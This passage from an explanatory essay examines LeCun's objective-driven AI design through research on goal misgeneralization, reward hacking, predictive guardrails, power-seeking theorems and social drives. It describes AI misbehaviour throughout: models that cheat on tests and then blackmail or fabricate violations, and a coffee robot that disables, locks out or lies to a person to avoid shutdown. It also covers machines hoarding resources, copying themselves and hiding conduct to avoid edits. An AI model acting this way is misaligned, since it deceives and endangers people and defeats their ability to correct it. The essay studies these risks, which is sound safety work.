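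The researchers then looked inside the agent. Like LeCun's design, it had a critic that predicted future rewards. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. The part that chose the actions had learned yet another goal. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. A commenter on Byrnes's post had suggested that the part of a machine that acts might come to pursue something other than what its critic rates highly. The fast policy in LeCun's robot, which learns to copy earlier plans, could go wrong in a similar way.

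In another game, agents got points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up a key was always useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, because they had learned to value keys for their own sake.

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned the right goal by continuing to train in the new levels, without any information about rewards there.

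Moving the coin worked because the researchers knew its position was the misleading clue. The makers of a household robot would have to guess which clues were misleading. If people mostly praised the robot in the living room, for example, it might come to value being in the living room.

LeCun's planner has some protection that the CoinRun agents lacked. Those agents acted on what they had learned and did not check the reward while playing. His planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to every state it predicts, so it would take into account a coin within reach of the plan, regardless of what the critic had learned. The critic's mistakes would mainly affect how the planner judges consequences after the plan ends, which are also the hardest for the makers to test.

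### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as the call-centre staff did when they cut callers off. Much recent research on reward hacking uses language models, and some experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat at one task may start to misbehave in others.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave an open language model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as by ending the program before any test ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did so almost every time. The researchers then put it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. In another, it could fabricate a violation by a human colleague to gain more influence. Its average misconduct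 across these and other tests rose along with the cheating. There was no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions mostly prevented the spread. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. This suggests that what a machine learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded act.

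Jose and Stastny also tried to produce this effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described cheating favourably and defended the view when challenged. But these stated opinions were a poor guide to how later training would change it. Once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

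The effect was narrower in other experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, though they became more deceptive in five of six other comparisons. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which practice with simple exploits made it easier for models to discover more serious ones, including tampering with the reward itself.

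A model taught good values may lose them if it is later rewarded for harmful behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a language model to follow a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without one, but by the end there was almost no difference.

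The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. In the models that had learned it, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without a constitution. Some of the good training survived in a separate experiment, where models that had learned to cheat at programming cheated less on simple writing tasks if they had first learned the constitution.

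This gives LeCun some support. The models had learned the constitution, so later rewards could weaken its influence, whereas a fixed intrinsic cost would not change. Harmful answers still reached 65% when Khursheed and his co-authors kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other requests. LeCun's cost would apply to the harmful plan itself, which is a stronger safeguard if the cost detects the harm.

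### Proposed repairs

Roman Leventov, who commented on drafts of Byrnes's post, responded by proposing to add an "altruism controller" to LeCun's design. It would track how much of a plan's cost comes from social drives and how much from drives such as saving energy. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. While a robot is opening a cupboard to look for a knife, saving energy can dominate, but its plan for the whole day should mostly concern people. If a plan departs from this balance, or the situation is new, the controller would make the robot think again at a higher level or adjust the module that proposes actions. Leventov accepts that the controller could fail too.

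In the kitchen, the scorer gives the plan to dart past the bystander a social cost of 0, so the plan looks unusually considerate. The controller would help here only if it also recognised the situation as unfamiliar.

Leventov also suggested training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan meets the standards of fields such as ethics and psychology. He thought the biggest obstacle might be that people disagree about those standards. Byrnes answered that even if only one person's opinion counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

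In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Leventov also suggested training separate networks to translate the machine's internal states into readable text. An engineer might then see "bystander frightened" next to an excellent social score and know that the scorer was wrong. Leventov didn't know how to train the translators alongside the critic, but thought engineers could work it out. Byrnes also sees promise in reading the critic. If people could tell what it rated highly, they could correct the machine's motives directly, without first writing a perfect cost. But the translators would also be learned networks, and might mistranslate the unfamiliar states that people most need to check.

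Leventov answered the problem of changing perception by treating "immutable" as a matter of degree. He would let the intrinsic cost change very slowly and under careful supervision. The most abstract parts of the world model would also have to learn slowly, perhaps changing little in any five-year period, so that the cost, the critic and the people in charge could keep up with them. That would limit the drift, but a company whose competitors updated their machines every few months would be under pressure to change its own faster.

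Designers could also penalise unfamiliar plans. In the kitchen, a penalty of 3 would raise the cost of darting through from 13 to 16, and the robot would go round. *When World Models Lie* (2026) mentions an earlier safety filter that treats all unfamiliar states as unsafe. The paper proposes a more flexible filter, which compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious when the errors are large. Byrnes thinks there may be a good idea here, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple a machine's ability to learn new things and do research. The penalty might also keep a robot from catching a falling child if it had never seen a child fall.

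LeCun proposes refining the objectives and guardrails gradually, which he compares to the development of airliners. In a 2025 conference interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that designing them was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the world's most heavily regulated industries, while AI has very little regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and government approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm is small.

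CoinRun fits LeCun's expectation, since the researchers saw the fault and largely removed it by adding some variety to the training levels. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* similarly retrains the world model on corrected versions of the planner's own proposals.

Byrnes doubts that this will be enough. He argues that engineers could not simply patch the scorer after finding a fault, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on unfamiliar inputs that a search has selected. He compares LeCun's paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that postpones the question of whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should stop other work on such a project until they have an answer. Otherwise they might discover, and perhaps publish, how to build capable machines that are indifferent to people before they know how to build ones that care.

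### Guardrails that predict consequences

Several groups have tested guardrails that predict the results of an action before allowing it. They tested them on language model agents that use computers or carry out household tasks, not on planners like LeCun's.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, to get a programming project running, might change the version of the programming language Python that the whole computer relies on. This fixes the immediate problem but later breaks other software. The paper's guardrail uses a second language model to predict an action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, and compares both with written safety policies. If the guardrail predicts a violation, it explains the risk and the agent has to propose a different action.

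On one set of tests, the guardrail raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87.0% to 99.0%. On another, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in web pages, it raised the share from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, rising from 22% to 35% on the first set and from 63.1% to 97.6% on the second. A guardrail that judged only the current situation achieved about 93% compliance on both. The researchers' study of the failures suggests that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written policies.

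In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that is technically closer to LeCun's design. It keeps a compact numerical summary of what the agent has done, predicts the next state in the same form, and estimates the risk from that prediction. Each check takes only about 25 milliseconds. The guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of recorded sequences in which harm built up over many steps. With live agents, it kept 90.38% of their usefulness but reached a safety rate of only 72.92%.

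The results in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) give the most reason to doubt that predictions make agents safer. The researchers tested four agents on digital office work and household tasks. In one version, an agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. This lowered the office safety scores of two agents and raised those of the other two. In a stricter version, the guardrail checked actions in advance and blocked those it rated too risky. The table compares agents without predictions to agents under the stricter version. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

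| Agent's model | Office safety | Office task completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Compulsory checks made all four agents safer at office work, but only one did better at the household tasks. In the office tests, the checks also led agents to process about 6.3 times as much text as they did without predictions.

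Zhao and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the predictions were often poor. Because most actions are harmless, a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases. Several models missed many more risks when they had to predict risks beyond the next action.

The other cause is that the agents didn't always use the predictions properly. When the researchers replaced the content of the predictions with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, its safety score reached 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule. The researchers also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and gave the agent the real result instead of a forecast. Its safety score was 84.7, no better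 than with ordinary predictions, because it still broke rules at later steps.

Only some of this carries over to LeCun's design. A language-model agent can misread a warning or treat a forecast as reassurance. LeCun's planner would choose whichever plan had the lowest predicted cost, so it couldn't disregard a prediction in that way. But his guardrails would depend just as much on accurate forecasts, which also become less reliable as plans get longer.

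The successes carry over less well than the weak forecasts do. SafePred compares predictions with written policies, such as a rule against storing passwords in plain text, and it is much easier to tell whether a password is visible than whether a person is suffering. Its agent also proposed one action at a time, so it tried few actions that the guardrail might misjudge. A planner that compared thousands of plans and chose the one the guardrail scored best would be far more likely to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

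## Would built-in drives restrain a machine more powerful than people?

Even if a machine scored harm to people correctly, it could still get a better overall score by gaining power or by stopping people from switching it off. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the 2019 Facebook debate in which LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio argued about this.

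One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that survival and power help with almost any goal. A program built to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it can't make money while switched off. Survival would then be an instrumental goal, something the program seeks only because it helps with another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to share instrumental goals like this.

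### A robot that only wants coffee

Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot would necessarily press the button, even though it has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 5% chance that the person switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.95 × 100 = 95 points. If it presses the button, it gets 100. In general,

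gain from disabling the person = p × V

where *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *V* is the value of everything the robot expects to achieve by staying on. If pressing the button costs nothing, any chance above zero is enough.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack carried a 10% chance that other people would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, pressing the button would be worth only 90 points, and the robot would leave the person alone. Russell answered that he had given the best solution to the problem he had defined. Zador's objection works for a robot that people can fight, but if a stronger robot faced less than a 5% risk of retaliation, attacking would again be its better option.

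Designers can add a penalty for harm. The table lists four plans for the robot. The last three remove the risk of a shutdown, and two of them take a little effort, which subtracts 1 or 2 points. Each penalty is 50 points.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty for harming a person | Penalties for harm and for blocking the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee and leave the person alone | 95 | 95 | 95 |
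| Disable the person | **100** | 50 | 50 |
| Lock the person out of the room | 99 | **99** | 49 |
| Send the person on a false errand | 98 | 98 | **98** |

Any harm penalty above 5 points stops the robot from disabling the person, as intended. But the robot then locks the door, and when the designers penalise that too, it lies. This is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem that Carlsmith described. Zador himself suggested a similar workaround, in which an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that people were trying to prevent that too.

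The designers could instead penalise the robot for anything that makes a shutdown less likely. However, doing its job well also makes a shutdown less likely, because people rarely switch off a robot they are pleased with. The designers would therefore have to teach the robot to tell good service from manipulation.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun said that the robot's motive to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true for a single cup, but people are most likely to want to stop a robot in the middle of a task, when it still has that motive. A robot with a permanent job never finishes. If it expects to fetch 1,000 cups at 100 points each, a 5% chance of permanent shutdown is an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 × 100 = 5,000 points, and a 50-point penalty for disabling the person no longer deters it.

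He also thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong financial reasons to release machines before they are safe enough. LeCun said that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger the climate, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them.

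LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones rested on his orangutan example. Turner later wrote that the example is some evidence that intelligent agents need not seek power, but that it doesn't show instrumental goals are weak. In the coffee problem, the instrumental goal is worth 5 points when one cup is at stake and 5,000 when a thousand are, so its strength depends on the stakes. Instrumental goals can also be strong in people. Most people want money as a means to other things, and many spend forty hours a week earning it.

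LeCun also argued that any machine can be physically attacked, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He added that a second machine built only to police a dangerous one would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. But a dangerous machine that had quietly taken over many computers would have more computing resources than the machine policing it, and would also be hard to attack physically. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the policing machines would be armed and might have faulty objectives themselves.

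Bengio thought the argument was mainly about whether people could handle objectives that don't quite match what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with humanity's survival.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, given what people know about its surroundings and its likely objective. He was working on a mathematical answer at the time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps options open.

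Suppose an agent must either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes from best to worst. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 99 rooms, shutdown would come first in only 1% of the rankings.

The paper defines the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

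POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

*V\** is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. *E* averages over the reward functions the agent might have. *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

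The theorems cover any reward function by considering every way of rearranging its rewards among states. If staying on offers a copy of everything that shutdown offers, staying on is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements as shutting down is. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that touches a ghost reaches only a "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's own score, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run average reward should therefore avoid the ghost.

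These results assume a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally, but the researchers admit that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing their settings can point them at different goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Krakovna and Kramar that reaches a similar conclusion about goals that agents learn in training, but adds that nobody yet knows whether trained systems represent shutdown as something to avoid. Turner became much more critical of the original result. In a 2023 note on his post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in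 MDPs*, he called the result correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of how rewards shape a trained system.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that machines would disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that would find power useful won't necessarily pursue it regardless of what else it cares about.

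He also questions the way outcomes are counted. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had ten permanent states and the hall still led to three rooms, Dreamland would contain the best outcome in 10 out of 13 rankings. Designers could then make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead treat all these states as one dull outcome, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

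Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to infer a probability of disaster from the theorems. It is a weaker defence of LeCun's robot, because we know roughly what drives that robot would have and can ask directly whether they would give it reasons to seek power.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

A robot with a hunger-like drive has a reason to secure its future electricity supply as well as to recharge. If its critic predicts that the owner may move house or stop paying the bill, the robot can lower the predicted cost by hiding spare batteries or gaining control of a generator. Pain gives it a reason to keep away anyone who might damage it, including a technician who has to open its casing. Curiosity makes it want to see inside a locked cupboard, so it has a reason to keep its freedom of movement. Turner and Smith note that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent to satisfy curiosity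 as well as to finish the game.

Each drive would be useful in a household robot, and none is explicitly about power. Empathy and submission would count against harmful ways of satisfying these drives, so the result would again depend on the weights and on which plans the machine recognised as harmful.

Whether the robot would resist shutdown depends on how its designers score the time it spends off. Suppose it loses 2 points an hour to discomfort while on and none while off. With ten hours ahead of it, the robot could avoid losing 20 points by switching itself off. If praise and new experiences turned that loss into a net gain of 1 point an hour, the robot would forfeit 10 points by shutting down, so it would have a reason to stay on. Designers could try to make the on and off scores equal, but the balance would shift whenever the robot expected a better or worse day.

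### Drives that switch off

Thirst stops when an animal has drunk enough, and drinking much more would harm it. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas proposes giving machines several drives of this kind. One simple version extends the earlier formula for being out of balance to several needs:

cost = w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …

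where each *x* is a current level, *t* its target and *w* its weight. A machine with a target of 100 paperclips would have no reason to make one more. Because the errors are squared, one large error costs more than several small ones, so the machine has a reason to attend to whichever need is furthest from its target. When all its needs are met, it can rest. Pihlakas expects this to limit the damage it might do and to leave it with little reason to resist interruption.

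This would remove the incentive to make paperclips forever, but a satisfied machine could still prepare for future needs. People stop drinking once they have had enough water, yet they build reservoirs and fight over rivers because they expect to be thirsty again. The critic module in LeCun's design would make the same kind of forecast.

A commenter described a related problem in which a machine wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is also "lazy", meaning it prefers to avoid effort. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin to make the number slightly more certain, but it could rent a server, copy its own program without the laziness, and leave the copy to build the fortress. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but doubted that it would have no downside for the machine, since it would be held responsible for what the copy did. He considers drives that switch off necessary but not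 sufficient for safety.

Agents have also had surprising difficulty learning when to stop. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested agents on a five-by-five grid for 400 steps at a time. They scored points for eating but lost points when they had too little or too much food in their bodies. A simple program with handwritten rules averaged 8.2 points, and an agent that moved at random averaged −90.75. Agents trained for about a million steps with three standard learning methods did no better than the random one, averaging between −90.7 and −92.4. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, scored −92.75 in its only trial. When more food was always better, one of the three learning methods scored 19.9, matching the handwritten rules.

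In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a task with no map. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, while random changes moved its level up or down. Both models usually kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often managed for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o-mini consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and reached 325 near the end. The level finished 10,978 above its target of 100. By then, consuming about 300 units at a step earned about 300 points, while the penalty for excess was around 110,000.

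The penalties in that run were correct and visible to the model, so a well-designed drive was not enough to produce moderate behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may have been copying the pattern of its own earlier answers. They collected examples of failure without reporting how often each kind occurred, and newer models might do much better. LeCun's planner would check the cost of every predicted state, so it resembles the handwritten rules more than it resembles these models.

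### Approval under unequal power

Social drives are supposed to restrain a machine when its other drives give it a reason to seek power. In his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks whether they would still restrain a machine that nobody could catch or punish. He answers with a debate between a pessimist and an optimist, who both represent his own thoughts.

The pessimist argues that Byrnes's own honesty depends on the possibility of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A machine far more capable than people could devise lies that had no realistic chance of discovery, so it would never picture being caught. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. A machine that wanted admiration and had no equals might brainwash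 people into adoring it, and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who can't be fooled or pressured. A Christian may ask what Jesus would think, and a child may want to live up to a cartoon hero. Neither would gain anything by brainwashing the imagined judge. Byrnes's honesty doesn't quite fit the pessimist's account either. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. He seems to fear failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being.

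The pessimist doubts that pride can last without real people to reinforce it, because people often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that even if humans need some real disapproval to keep behaving well, programmers might find out why and build a machine that doesn't need it.

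Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive even when a machine is far more powerful than people, but only if it acquires them in the right way. He therefore wants its pride in honesty to grow out of a delight in understanding. His evidence is thin. Lee had to win elections, and his government detained opponents without trial. Ordinary life supports both sides, since some drivers who scrape a parked car on an empty street leave a note and others drive away.

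Fear of discovery alone would be a poor safeguard. Byrnes points out that a ruthless machine that feared being caught would wait until it had a very good plan. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as an honest machine's.

In a second exchange, the pessimist worries that a machine's sympathy could slowly override its pride. A machine that wants everyone to feel bliss, but is too proud to break social norms, might gradually change the norms until people accepted a life on drugs. The optimist replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and be ashamed. He adds that there should be a workable level of sympathy, strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it overrides every other motive, though neither of them knows what that level is. Byrnes concludes that the danger is real but possible to avoid.

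### Would the machine accept a correction?

By the end of the 2019 exchange, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that people must be able to change a machine's objective, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective. He thought they disagreed about how likely someone was to accidentally build a very powerful machine whose objective people couldn't change. Bengio replied that the more powerful an agent is, the more easily it can exploit a faulty objective and the more harm each mistake does, which leaves people less time to react.

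An agent that understands how an edit would change its drives has a reason to avoid the edit. Suppose a robot pesters its owner for company, and its makers plan to weaken that drive. The robot predicts 300 hours of company next year if they leave the drive alone and 100 if they weaken it. It would be content with 100 hours after the edit, but it judges the edit by its current drive and so counts it as a loss of 200 hours. The same reasoning applies to good drives, such as the maternal instinct that Hinton expects most caring machines to want to keep.

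A simple robot that planned only ten seconds ahead would never work this out. LeCun's drive to submit could also make a more capable robot accept the edit, if the penalty for disobedience outweighed the loss of company. But the coffee problem then returns, because the robot might avoid the edit without disobeying anyone, for example by hiding from its makers that it pesters people.

Pihlakas suggests designing machines to expect their targets to change. Having a target would not by itself make a machine accept a new one. If a machine has a target of 100 paperclips and its owner changes it to 50, the new outcome is 50 too few by the original target. The machine would need the goal of meeting whatever target people set, but it might then persuade them to set an easy one. Pihlakas lists both accepting new targets and not inducing people to set them among the details that researchers still have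 to work out and test.

As a remedy, Russell proposed in 2019 that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that was unsure what people valued would leave things alone when it didn't know their value. It could also treat a correction as information about what people want. A robot with LeCun's intrinsic cost could not have this doubt, because its drives define what counts as good for it.

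Byrnes thinks that permanently fixing some of a machine's values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, would prevent moral progress and might make the machine break when technology or ideas change. But if people can keep changing all of its values, nobody can predict what values it will have later. He finds both choices unacceptable and has no solution.

A willingness to accept correction matters most in a machine powerful enough to refuse it. Owners of an ordinary household robot can unplug it and send it back whether or not it cooperates. If the makers of a more powerful machine got this motive wrong, they might not be able to fix it afterwards.
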